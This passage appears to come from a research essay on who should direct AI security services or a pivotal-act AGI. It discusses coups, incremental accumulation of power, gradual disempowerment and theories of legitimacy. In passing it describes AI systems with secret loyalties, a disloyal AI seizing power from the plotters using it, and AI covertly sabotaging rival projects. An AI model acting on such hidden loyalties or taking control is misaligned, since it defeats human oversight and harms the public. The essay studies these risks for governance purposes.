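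Law-following AI would be most useful where punishment after the event is weakest, such as in government. O'Keefe and colleagues point out in the proceedings that officials often have legal immunity, that the government may pay their damages, and that a president may pardon them. An AI agent that merely carries out its user's intentions would also lack a human official's fear of prison or disgrace. The agent would therefore have to refuse before any harm occurred. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them any power. For a security service, testers might pose as the director, order illegal surveillance of an opposition candidate, and check that the service refuses.

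The workshop proceedings also claim that law is a more legitimate limit on AI than a developer's moral views, because elected legislatures make laws, recognised sources record them, and courts settle disputes about them. The point about elected legislatures applies only to democracies. If a dictatorship bans opposition parties, a service that follows its law will help arrest their members.

Even in a democracy, somebody must decide what the law means. Suppose a statute lets the services disable "any computer that gravely endangers public safety", and the director orders them to disable the servers protesters use to organise. A service that followed the literal wording might comply, while one that considered the statute's purpose of stopping dangerous AI might refuse. Participants at the workshop discussed which method of interpretation to use but did not settle the question. They also considered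 having AI agents predict how a court would rule. That would work reasonably well with independent judges, but if the director filled the courts with allies, the service would predict the allies' rulings and obey the director. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal.

The director may also be able to change the law. A head of government with a loyal majority in the legislature can quickly legalise surveillance that was illegal, and the service will then carry it out. Forethought warns that some preparations for a coup may already be legal.

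A worldwide service must also choose which country's law to follow. If it follows only the director's law, it may do things abroad that the people there have forbidden. If it follows local law wherever it operates, a government could protect its own dangerous AI project by making inspections illegal. A treaty could set common rules for its members, but the service would still have to choose which law to follow when dealing with other countries.

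Giving AI services the ability to refuse also means trusting their judgement again. A service might wrongly refuse an order to stop a real attack, and Drexler's protection works only if such mistakes are rare. A wrongful refusal is usually less dangerous than an AI system acting on its own plans, because people can still try to do the job another way, though they may not have time.

### Written rules, suppliers and split command

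Forethought also proposes that AI developers write rules against helping with coups into their model specs, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave and are used to train it. The rules would require AI systems to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or insert secret loyalties. Contracts with governments would contain similar limits, which a government could not change alone. But a developer can change its own model specs, and a government that dislikes the terms may be able to find a more cooperative supplier or build its own system.

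An AI system must also recognise a coup before it can refuse to help with one. Forethought notes that some preparations resemble legal activities such as lobbying, and that repairing a computer system and attacking it both start with searching for a flaw. Recognising a coup would be especially difficult for bounded services. A service that identifies faces in photographs cannot tell whether its list will help to find terrorists or members of parliament. Giving each service a narrow task keeps it from making its own plans, but also prevents it from seeing the director's plans. Forethought suggests that people review logs of many sessions together, which would help only if the reviewers were independent and could understand the logs.

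Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage if one of them proved disloyal. Their own suppliers would have to be independent too, because five drone makers that used AI from one laboratory could all have the same hidden fault. Buying this way does little about a disloyal buyer, because a director who receives obedient systems from five suppliers controls all of them. There may also be no second supplier of similar quality if AI research speeds up as sharply as Drexler thinks it might.

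Splitting command limits the director's power more directly. Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general would still need their cooperation. Alternatively, several officials could have to approve orders to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto them. Both arrangements bring back people who can refuse orders. They would work best if different bodies appointed those people, since a director who could dismiss them would eventually find obedient replacements.

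Security services would often have too little time to collect signatures. The officials would then have to approve a general policy in advance, such as disabling any drone that approaches a nuclear plant, and would not see each target. Forethought also tentatively suggests barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. This rule would help prevent a domestic coup, but it would not protect foreigners, who would be most of a worldwide service's targets.

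Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, because removing them would harm other powerful people, who would resist, and because some leaders would consider a coup only if it were easy. It also argues that leaders who do not know who will be able to seize power have reason to support the safeguards in advance. These are good reasons to adopt the safeguards before the services exist, but they are weaker once one director commands most of the services, because that director knows who could seize power and has less to fear from anyone who objects.

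### The director of a pivotal act

A pivotal act has the same problem if its AGI obeys orders. A team that used the AGI to burn the world's GPUs, as in Yudkowsky's example, would from the beginning have the exclusive access that Forethought warns about, because the plan could not work without it. The AGI's obedience would not make the team stop after the GPUs were gone. Soares hopes that competent alignment researchers would hand over the larger decisions, but that would depend on the people giving the orders.

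Some writers instead imagine an AGI that takes control and acts on human values without waiting for instructions. Drexler objects that nobody could define those values in a way most people would accept, that people would not trust the system, and that powerful actors would try to stop it before it took over. The team would have less power to give orders later, but it would still have great influence when it chose the values.

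In both approaches, who commands the AI matters only if the AI obeys. Forethought notes that plotters who unwittingly used a disloyal AI might succeed for a while and then lose power to it. Yudkowsky regards this loss of control as the main danger, and for a laboratory that cannot prevent it, it is a more urgent problem than the laboratory's own ambitions. If Drexler is right that bounded services are easier to control than an AGI, the conduct of the people directing them becomes the main problem sooner under his approach.

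The proposed remedies are easier to apply to security services than to a pivotal act. Legislatures could pass laws for the services, several officials could share command, and testers could check for refusals before deployment. A laboratory preparing a pivotal act in secret would find most of this difficult. A law-following AGI would almost certainly refuse to burn the world's GPUs, since that would mean destroying other people's property in nearly every country. The same AGI might agree to disable a data centre if a valid law authorised it, so a director who wanted to disable many would have good reason to seek control of the legislature.

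## How many approved steps can add up to decisive power

A director can gain decisive power without staging a coup or breaking a law. Suppose a legislature creates AI security services to inspect shipments of advanced chips. A year later, the director asks for access to electricity records, because smugglers have learned to avoid the ports. The director then asks for drones to look at sites that use suspicious amounts of electricity, for authority to shut down a site that refuses inspection, and for the same authority in allied countries. Each request closes a real gap in protection, and a conscientious legislator could vote for all of them. By the end, the director can find and disable almost any large computer in the world, even though nobody ever proposed giving the director that much power.

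The legislator compares each request with the powers the service already has on the day of the vote, so drones seem a modest addition to a service that already reads everyone's electricity records. The benefit is easy to describe, perhaps as a particular smuggler the drones would have caught. But the drones also slightly raise the chance that the director will one day be beyond anyone's control. Everyone bears that risk, and no committee is responsible for adding it up across approvals.

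Earlier steps also weaken those who might object to later ones. An ally that has disbanded its own inspectors cannot easily threaten to leave. A politician who predicted that the drones would lead to disaster will find it harder to get people to listen about the shutdowns if no disaster has followed.

### Kahn's small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general form of this problem in markets in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". Travellers decide trip by trip whether to drive, fly or take the train, and investment follows their choices. As Living Economics summarises the argument, people might have chosen a different mix of transport if some of the money spent on roads and air travel had been equally available for railways, but no individual purchase offered them that choice. Kahn writes that a hundred consumers who each choose an option would not necessarily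 have voted for the combined result if someone had presented it "for their explicit consideration", in a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016).

Kahn does not say that they would have voted against it. Legislators who approved every extension of a security service might also have approved the final result if somebody had described it to them at the start, in which case their only complaint would be that nobody had asked them.

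A legislature is also better placed than Kahn's consumers, who each controlled only their own spending. It makes all the decisions itself, so it can review them and refuse the next one. Living Economics suggests offering people the full range of alternatives as one large choice. It says only a government can do this, but that governments often fail to because of special interests or lack of foresight.

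### Ten steps of five points

Suppose a treaty appoints a reviewer to keep the director from becoming too strong. The reviewer measures enforcement capacity, meaning the ability to find and disable dangerous machines, and rejects any step that would raise the director's share of the world's total by more than five percentage points. The director starts with 20 per cent and proposes ten steps of five points each. The reviewer applies the rule correctly and approves all ten, which leaves the director with 70 per cent.

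| Steps permitted | Director's share | Everyone else's share | How much of everyone else's capacity must combine to match the director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 2 | 30% | 70% | 43% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | 55% | 45% | They cannot match it |
| 10 | 70% | 30% | They cannot match it |

After the seventh step, the director has more capacity than the rest of the world combined. The reviewer has no reason to treat that step differently, because it adds five points like the others. In real conflicts, a smaller force sometimes wins. But resistance would become impractical well before the seventh step, because it would need a coalition with two-thirds of everyone else's capacity, which would already be very hard to assemble. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control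 over AI as non-linear, because minor disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

A stricter limit on each step would not solve the problem. With a limit of one point, the director would need fifty steps instead of ten, and could divide any large purchase into small ones.

The treaty could instead cap the director's total share. If the cap were 40 per cent, the reviewer would permit the first four steps and refuse the fifth, however small or useful it was. The director would gain nothing by splitting an expansion into smaller steps. To go further, the director would have to ask the members to raise the cap, and they would have to discuss how powerful they want the director to be. But the refused step might be the one that would have stopped an attack. The cap could also fail in the same way as the original rule if the members raised it to 45 per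 cent, then to 50, and so on.

A cap also applies when the director's share grows without any step on its part. Suppose the director has 40 of 100 units of capacity, and other states retire 20 of their units under a disarmament agreement. The director now has half of the remaining 80 units without having bought any. A reviewer who examines only the director's requests would miss this change, because there was no request. Under a 40 per cent cap, the director would have to scrap about 13 units, or the other states would have to keep more of theirs.

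Nobody knows how to measure the director's total power, because drones, satellites, access to other people's computers and legal authority have no common unit. One software update might double what the existing drones can do without adding any drones. A camera network and a fleet of drones may each be fairly harmless until somebody connects them. The director may be able to commandeer an ally's equipment in a crisis, and governments keep much of what they own secret.

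The economic historian Robert Higgs had a similar problem when studying the growth of government. He remarked that changes in a government's scope and power do not leave the easily retrieved numerical record that economists usually work with (quoted in the blog Liberty and Responsibility, 2013). A cap would therefore have to rely on rough measures, such as the number of armed drones or of sites the director can shut down remotely, and the director would have an incentive to expand whatever those measures left out.

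### The 2001 authorization

The United States Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Its main clause allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. The stated purpose is to prevent future terrorism against the United States "by such nations, organizations or persons".

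Those last words came out of hard bargaining. The White House had asked for power to "deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression", whoever was responsible, according to Vermeule's *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (2008). Legislators refused, partly because a president with that power might never have needed to ask Congress again before using force against terrorism. They also refused to give the president standing authority to spend whatever he thought necessary. Minutes before the vote, they rejected a request to add the words "in the United States", which would have expressly allowed military force at home. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, called the result "tight enough" to protect constitutional limits, according to The Nation's *2 Decades of Military Force Got Us Nowhere*.

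Government lawyers supplied the term "associated forces", which does not appear in the clause, reasoning that a country at war may also fight groups that join its enemy. They first applied the authorization to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and then to armed groups that had entered the fight alongside them. Congress used the phrase in a law on military detention at the end of 2011. The Obama administration later extended the authorization to Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq but had since broken with al-Qaeda, and to al-Shabaab in Somalia, which did not exist in 2001.

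The list of countries also grew. TRANSCEND Media Service's *The Authorization for Use of Military Force Created an ‘Open-Ended War’* (2018) reports that the Congressional Research Service found 37 references to the authorization in presidential statements between 2001 and 2015, covering 14 countries. The article puts the total by 2018 at 21. The Nation gives 22, citing a report by Stephanie Savell of Brown University's Costs of War Project. The rise from 14 to 22 may overstate how many countries presidents added after 2015, because the count of 14 covers only unclassified operations and the figures may not all have been compiled the same way.

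Even 22 countries may understate the reach of American counterterrorism. In *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, Savell (2021) counts 85 countries where the United States carried out what it called counterterrorism operations between 2018 and 2020. The government had therefore not publicly cited the authorization for at least 63 of them. Presidents have to report only operations in which American troops are in hostilities or about to be. Common Dreams (2021), reporting on Savell's analysis, warned that repealing the authorization would not be enough to end the war on terror.

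Common Dreams also describes an al-Shabaab attack that killed three Americans at a base in Manda Bay, Kenya. American forces fired back and killed five attackers. Troops sent abroad for a limited purpose can be drawn into fighting in this way, and withdrawing them afterwards may look like a defeat. Savell repeats a criticism that the executive had not adequately warned Congress that the country could be sliding into conflict in several African states.

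The parallel with the reviewer is imperfect. Presidents added new countries without a congressional vote on each one, and Congress mostly did not stop them. The authorization also expanded when the United States could use force, whereas the reviewer was measuring the director's share of capacity. Still, legislators saw the danger of an open-ended grant and wrote a limit against it, and the limit failed because the people using the power also interpreted it. A treaty that let AI security services act against "rogue AI projects and those who assist them" could expand in much the same way if the director's lawyers decided who had assisted.

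### Do emergency powers recede?

Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government in the United States has grown like a ratchet. Several measures of its size jumped during the world wars and the Great Depression, then fell afterwards but stayed above their earlier trend. He thinks government's authority followed the same pattern. Conscription, for example, gives a government a new power over its citizens, whereas hiring more soldiers only expands what it already does. Conscription also conceals part of the cost of a war, because the government does not have to raise taxes to attract volunteers. A director who required companies to open their data centres to inspection without compensation would conceal costs in the same way.

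Some of what a government adds during a crisis remains afterwards because agencies and the people who benefit from them resist cuts, and because court rulings become precedents. Higgs puts more weight on changes in belief. During the Second World War, Americans saw officials decide who could use rubber and aluminium while elections and freedom of worship continued, and many concluded that the old warnings about government control had been exaggerated. The politician who warned about the drones would likewise seem to have exaggerated.

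In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) reply that the ratchet theory has no mechanism that lets emergency powers rise but keeps them from falling. They also think it makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of people who agree to such powers. They attribute the growth of executive power more to long-term changes in technology and population, and point out that individual rights have grown too. Their first objection is too strong, because Higgs had proposed several mechanisms. But a plausible mechanism can still be weak, and crises may only have sped up changes that would have happened anyway.

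The evidence is mixed. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during the Civil War. He said the country would not keep such measures in peacetime, just as a patient would not keep taking emetics after recovering. The right returned after the war. After the London bombings of 2005, the British government asked Parliament to let police hold terrorism suspects without charge for 90 days instead of 14. As Vermeule describes, the proposal became a political crisis and the government lost the vote. Parliament agreed to 28 days, and the limit fell back to 14 in 2011.

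A Senate committee in the 1970s found 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president extraordinary emergency powers, and four obsolete states of emergency still in effect, according to the history website Bunk. New York City's rent controls date from the Second World War, the economics website Econlib notes. Vermeule observes that Congress put expiry dates on many of the most controversial parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law of October 2001, but later made most of those parts permanent.

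Sweden stayed out of both world wars but built a large state anyway, which seems to count against Higgs. One participant in a debate on Econlib (2014) replied that the Swedish figures still show the effects of those crises. Another pointed out that the constitutional amendment allowing an American income tax came before the First World War, which fits the idea of a longer trend.

These cases suggest that whether a power lasts depends heavily on whether somebody must act to keep it or to end it. The British limit fell because ministers had to ask Parliament to renew the 28 days and eventually did not. The four American emergencies continued because somebody had to end them and nobody did. The 2001 authorization has no expiry date either. AI security services would also lack the usual occasion for giving up emergency powers, the end of the emergency, because the danger that somebody will build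 a catastrophic AI would not end as wars do.

For the same reason, a permanent increase in power might be justified. Posner and Vermeule say it is not clear that ratchets are bad, and in *Emergencies and political change* they say that crises can free governments from paralysis. If the threat has permanently increased, protection may have to increase with it. But outsiders would know less about the threat than the director, so they would find it hard to tell whether the increase in power was necessary.

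### When nobody intends the result

In the examples so far, a director asks for more power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to do the work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the systems no longer depend on keeping people satisfied. Companies and governments that hold back from replacing people with AI lose ground to those that do not.

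Governments have historically extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on taxes from AI profits with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their citizens. They argue that governments would automate their armed forces to keep up with rival countries, and their administration to save money. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft and even interpret laws. An oversight board might need more AI to understand the AI it was overseeing.

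AI security services would then gain strength even if their director never asked for more power. Each ministry would replace its inspectors with AI for ordinary budgetary reasons, and strikes and tax revolts would lose their force. People might be richer and safer than before but have less influence or, in the worst case, be unable to secure even their basic needs. The director might not benefit either, because a head of government who signs whatever the systems recommend holds decisive power only formally.

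Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that the pressures reinforce one another. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend those profits on influencing politicians and public opinion, which helps it replace more workers. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario makes the process look too smooth. It includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Workers and voters who expected to become powerless might organise while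 they still had some influence.

This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast, but it does not show that the opposition would win. Jedlička claims only that more futures are possible than the gradual accounts allow. Opposition could also speed up the process if governments responded to unrest by buying more surveillance and enforcement. The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive a government's financial independence from its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore describes the pressures more convincingly than it predicts where they lead.

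### Whether a pivotal act forces an open decision

A pivotal act might seem to have an advantage here. Burning the world's GPUs is a single, drastic measure that nobody could mistake for a slight extension of existing policy. If a government proposed it in parliament, those voting on it or opposing it would know what it involved. This would be close to the single large choice that Living Economics recommends.

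But the act would become visible only when the chips burned, which is too late for a vote. A laboratory planning it would have strong reasons to keep it secret from its rivals. The decision would be open only to the team, whose members would know what they were choosing. Some candidate acts might never become visible. If an AI quietly sabotaged every hostile project, the public could think those projects had failed on their own.

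The laboratory may also have reached that position through small steps. Its board approves a larger training run, then more autonomy for the AI in research, then access to robotic laboratories, each for good commercial reasons. By the time anyone suggests a pivotal act, the laboratory can already carry one out and only has to decide whether to do so.

Security services give outsiders more opportunities to object than a pivotal act does, though each step can seem too minor to fight over. The services' creators could help by publishing the largest share of capacity they ever expect the director to need and putting that figure to a vote before the first deployment. They would have to hold another vote whenever the director wanted to exceed the figure, and agree beforehand that someone other than the director would decide what counted towards it. In the worked example, the vote would need to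 come before the seventh step, while the other states together could still enforce a refusal.

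## What would give anyone the right to direct AI security services

Voters can limit a director's power, but they may have no right to give anyone power over people outside the electorate. A parliament can authorise a police force for its own country. Its right to authorise the same force to break into laboratories on another continent is much less clear, however tightly it controls the force's budget.

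Someone who directs AI security services might prevent every attack and be very popular, and still have no right to the job. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. Ruling here includes making rules and imposing consequences for breaking them. Arguments about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually about whether it actually has the right to rule, which an opinion poll would not settle.

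According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, the sociologist Max Weber thought that people may have faith in a political order because it is old, because they trust its rulers, or because they trust its legality. He thought this faith makes behaviour more stable than self-interest or habit does. A director whose AI services had replaced soldiers and officials would depend less on that faith, and could use AI to win the public over. Widespread obedience or even approval would then be poor evidence that the director had a right to command.

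### Four standards

The simplest standard is the consent of states, under which a body has the right to act if states created it through the recognised procedures of international law. Stricter versions also require states to renew their consent periodically. Outsiders can easily check consent by looking at which governments have signed the treaty.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, thought that an authority could be legitimate because of the service it does the people who obey it. In *The Problem of Authority* he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's, and defends this "service conception" against its critics. *The Service Conception* gives two of its main conditions. Under the "normal justification thesis", a person must conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by intending to follow the authority's commands than by not doing so. For example, a driver already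 has reason to avoid a flooded road, and she avoids it more reliably if she obeys a flood warden who can see the river. Under the "independence condition", the matter must be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. An aunt might choose better husbands for her nieces than they would, but she has no authority to choose them, because it is more important that the nieces decide for themselves. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, examines a further condition, that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate.

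Many critics think Raz's test justifies too much. *The Limits of Razian Authority* considers Scott Hershovitz's objection that the test does not deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. It treats this objection as more serious than the complaint that Raz puts no limits on what an authority may command. The philosopher David Estlund calls the underlying mistake the "expert/boss fallacy", because knowing better than other people does not make someone their boss.

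The political philosopher Philip Pettit starts from the idea that people are free when nobody has the capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not anybody uses that capacity (summarised in Rost 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may go for years without a beating, but he depends on his master's mood. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes the remedy as "antipower", the ability to exercise reciprocal power over the people and institutions that govern one's life. Pettit accepts that a state can use force without dominating its citizens, provided they share equally in controlling it.

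Buchanan and Keohane wrote their own standard for bodies such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund. They made it less demanding than justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and cannot make much progress towards it without working institutions. It has three main criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights, such as the rights to physical security, liberty and subsistence.
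- **Comparative benefit.** The institution provides benefits that people could not otherwise obtain. Its claim weakens if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would provide significantly more without excessive costs of changing over.
- **Institutional integrity.** The institution's conduct does not depart egregiously from its own procedures and goals. The United Nations programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food did badly here, because more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

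An institution's claim is stronger the more of these criteria it meets, and the more fully. Buchanan and Keohane also expect it to have the continuing consent of democratic states and to give outsiders enough information to judge it. They were writing about bodies that generally do not use force, so an organisation that wrecks other people's computers ought to meet a stricter standard.

### A data centre outside the treaty

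Suppose forty states have signed a treaty against training AI systems above a certain size and appointed a director to run AI security services. The services conclude that a data centre in a state that never signed is training such a system. The coalition orders the host state to stop the training. The host state replies that the data centre is used for weather forecasting, and a week later the services destroy its cooling system. Nobody is hurt. The coalition refuses to publish its evidence, saying that doing so would reveal its collection methods.

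Under the consent standard, the director may have the right to do this in the forty member states but has no right to do it in the host state. Consent also obliges the members to pay their share and not obstruct the services, but the host state has no such obligations.

Raz's standard could favour the coalition. The host state already has a strong reason not to let anyone on its territory build a machine that might kill its people, and preventing this is probably more important than deciding the question alone. If the coalition knows more about the danger, the host state would do better by obeying. The coalition could therefore have authority over a state with no AI experts but not over one whose engineers know exactly what is being built. This authority would also be narrow, since a right to order the training to stop would not include a right to choose the host state's economic policy.

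The difficulty is knowability, because the host state cannot check whether the coalition is right. A good record would give it good reason to take the next accusation seriously, for example if independent inspectors had found banned training at nineteen of the last twenty sites that the services disabled. But Rost points out that a governor far more capable than the people it governs can change the circumstances in which they judge it and shape the measures they use. A human director with very capable AI could do some of this too. No one can observe a catastrophe that the services prevented, and a director who chose which twenty sites to open to inspectors could easily produce a good record.

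On Pettit's view, the host state has a complaint even before the strike, because it has been at the coalition's mercy since the services became able to reach it. A neighbour they never touch has the same complaint. Letting the host state challenge the director before a tribunal that could stop the strike or order compensation would reduce the domination, but a promise to use the services sparingly would not. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks that nobody can eliminate the possibility of such interference and that it would be undesirable to try, and he would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. This seems the more useful aim for a security service, because any service that can stop an unwilling builder of dangerous AI can also stop an innocent weather forecaster.

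The case is hardest to decide under Buchanan and Keohane's standard. One strike that hurts nobody probably meets the test of minimal moral acceptability, but a series of strikes that cut power to hospitals would not. The comparative benefit depends on whether inspection or negotiation could have worked. The coalition's integrity depends on whether it follows its own rules. If the treaty required a vote and two warnings, a director who skipped the vote and gave one warning would weaken the coalition's claim. The host state cannot judge most of this without the evidence. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that persistently withholds such information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic inspect the car. They think outsiders may then presume the institution illegitimate until it gives them reason to think otherwise.

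### Secret evidence

Lazar's work on AI and political authority bears on the coalition's secrecy. He thinks that people who hold power over others must justify what they use it for, how they use it and why they are the right people to hold it. Wise decisions meet only the first demand. He also requires publicity: a reasonably competent member of the governed community must be able to find out whether the power is used in the right way and by the right people. In one example, a town secretly appoints 100 constables to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of who they are. If a constable then orders someone to pick up litter, she cannot prove that she was appointed, and Lazar doubts that her order gives the person any reason to obey.

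Lazar does not require an explanation of every decision. Explaining the system that makes the decisions can be enough, and citizens do not need to understand all of its technical details. The coalition could therefore keep its intercepted messages secret but publish the treaty's rules, the standard of proof, the names of the officials who approved the strike and the results of independent tests of the services' error rate. This would show much of how the coalition uses its power. It would not make the coalition the right body to use that power in the host state, because Lazar thinks the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation by the governed, and the people there have not authorised the coalition.

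A defender of the coalition might say that accuracy matters more than explanation when lives are at stake. Lazar considers a patient who sensibly prefers an effective but mysterious treatment to a weaker one that doctors understand. He replies that trials can show the treatment works, and that patients have good reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. The host state has much less reassurance, because nobody can run a trial in which the services leave half of the suspected catastrophic projects alone, and the coalition's members may be the host state's rivals.

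The coalition might also be unable to explain itself. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it all. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program that predicts reoffending, even though the company kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits. The company could have disclosed those workings, which were a fairly simple statistical model. A superhuman service might infer a building's purpose from millions of small variations in electricity use, in a way that no judge could check step by step. If the director can say only that the services are very confident, the member states are in much the same position as the host state.

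### The same strike by a laboratory

Suppose a private laboratory uses its AGI to destroy the same cooling system at the same hour, and also keeps its evidence secret. This would be a pivotal act only if the data centre were the one place where anyone was close to building a catastrophic system, and if its loss removed the danger for a long time.

| Standard | The coalition's strike | The laboratory's strike |
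|---|---|---|
| Consent of states | Forty states agreed to the rules; the host state did not | No state agreed |
| Raz's service conception | Possible, if the host state can check the coalition's record | Very unlikely, since the laboratory gave no order that anyone could follow |
| Pettit's non-domination | Outsiders remain under the services' power for as long as the services exist | Everyone is under the laboratory's power for as long as it can strike again |
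| Buchanan and Keohane's standard | Presumption against the coalition, which it could rebut | The laboratory is not a governing institution, and would fail if it acted as one |

The coalition does better under three of the standards than a laboratory that acts once in secret, because the coalition lasts. Outsiders can judge it by whether it warns people before it acts, by the record it builds up, and by whether it follows its own procedures, but they have almost nothing by which to judge the laboratory.

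Under Pettit's standard, the problem with the coalition's power is that it lasts. If the laboratory destroyed its AGI the next morning and could not rebuild it, it would no longer dominate everybody else, while the coalition could still disable a computer in the host state ten years later. The laboratory has this advantage only if it really gives up its power. If the engineers kept a copy or could make another, a few people would still have power over the whole world, which would have no means of controlling them, whereas the coalition's members could at least vote.

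The laboratory could also say that it claimed only that destroying the cooling system was permissible in the circumstances, never that it had a right to rule. This smaller claim needs a different defence.

### The emergency argument

A passer-by who sees smoke may break down a stranger's door to rescue a child without the owner's permission, though she may owe him a new door. The rescue does not give her a right to keep a key or inspect the house later. Philosophers disagree about whether necessity makes such an act right or merely excuses a wrong, but on either view the owner does not have to obey her afterwards.

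Lazar's account leaves room for such an argument. He allows that a good enough end can override objections to how people use power, provided they could not achieve a comparably valuable end by less objectionable means. Even then, he thinks a "moral residue" remains. The laboratory might owe compensation to the data centre's owner, and might owe everyone an explanation and the surrender of its AGI.

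This is probably the best defence of a pivotal act, and it fits well with Soares's plan to end the danger and leave the larger decisions to others. But the defence covers only what the emergency requires, and a single act may not be enough. If another company starts to build the same kind of system a year later, the laboratory has to act again or let the company continue. An AGI ordered to prevent every future attempt would in practice enforce a permanent law, and the original emergency would not give its owners the right to make one.

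A standing security service is harder to justify than a pivotal act. Necessity can excuse people for acting without permission when there is no time to ask, and it might excuse a fire brigade for each door it breaks down. But a brigade also trains crews, inspects factories and decides which districts get a station, mostly when nothing is on fire. It needs a law for these activities, and its founders had time to pass one because they knew there would be fires. Similarly, the director of a security service that has operated for ten years can no longer claim there was no time to ask for permission.

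The director might answer that lack of time was never the obstacle. The coalition asked the host state to join every year, the host state refused every year, and the danger remains. This is a good argument for strikes, since people may defend themselves as often as somebody endangers them. It is a much weaker argument for the surveillance in Drexler's plan, which involves watching a great many people before anyone knows of a particular threat. Nobody can point to an emergency that made it necessary to watch a particular university on a particular day. Permanent surveillance needs ordinary authorisation, from the people being watched or from institutions that can represent them.

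Buchanan and Keohane allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution might be legitimate even if it fails one or two of their criteria. This requires that there is no feasible alternative, that life without the institution would be sufficiently grim, and that people have reason to believe it has the resources and political will to correct its failings. A new security service set up in a hurry might qualify. The first two conditions could hold for decades, but a service that had promised an appeals court for twenty years without creating one would no longer meet the third.

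In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months to preserve the existing constitution. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, who took office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. The arrangement worked as long as other Romans could judge the dictator's conduct and punish him for staying on. Rost also cites John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino's criticism that later emergency powers on this model have had stronger means of granting power than of ensuring a return to normal.

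A treaty could copy the six-month term and have a separate body decide whether the emergency continues, but if the danger is permanent, that body will have good reason to renew the term every time. Rost considers a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, compulsory renewal and human power to dissolve it, and still concludes that better institutional design would not solve the problem of permanent domination by something so much more capable. A human director is a milder case, but only while the people who renew the term can understand what the services do and replace the director.

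### Consent that counts for little

A coalition that cannot rely on necessity forever will want more states to consent. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that state consent confers as much legitimacy as governments claim, because many governments do not represent their people and systematically violate their rights, and so have no legitimacy to pass on to an international body. If the host state is a dictatorship, its refusal to join is weak evidence of what its people want, but they might still oppose the strike. The coalition can discount the dictator's objection without having anyone's agreement to the strike. Similarly, if any of the forty members are dictatorships, their consent does not show that their people agree.

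One reason to respect every state's veto is that it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that it would also protect tyrannies, and that strong states usually threaten weak ones more outside international institutions than inside them. The second point is plausible for trade but less convincing for AI security services, because the coalition would give its strongest members a way to intervene in other countries that they might not otherwise have.

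Buchanan and Keohane's alternative is to strongly presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. A few of these states could refuse without making the institution illegitimate, and the refusal of a democracy waging an unjust war would hardly count against a body set up to restrain such wars. Similarly, the refusal of a democracy building a catastrophic AI would hardly count against a body set up to stop such AIs. But Buchanan and Keohane admit that democracies tend to neglect foreigners and to be richer than other states. A coalition of rich democracies could have the full support of its own voters and carry out all its strikes in poor countries.

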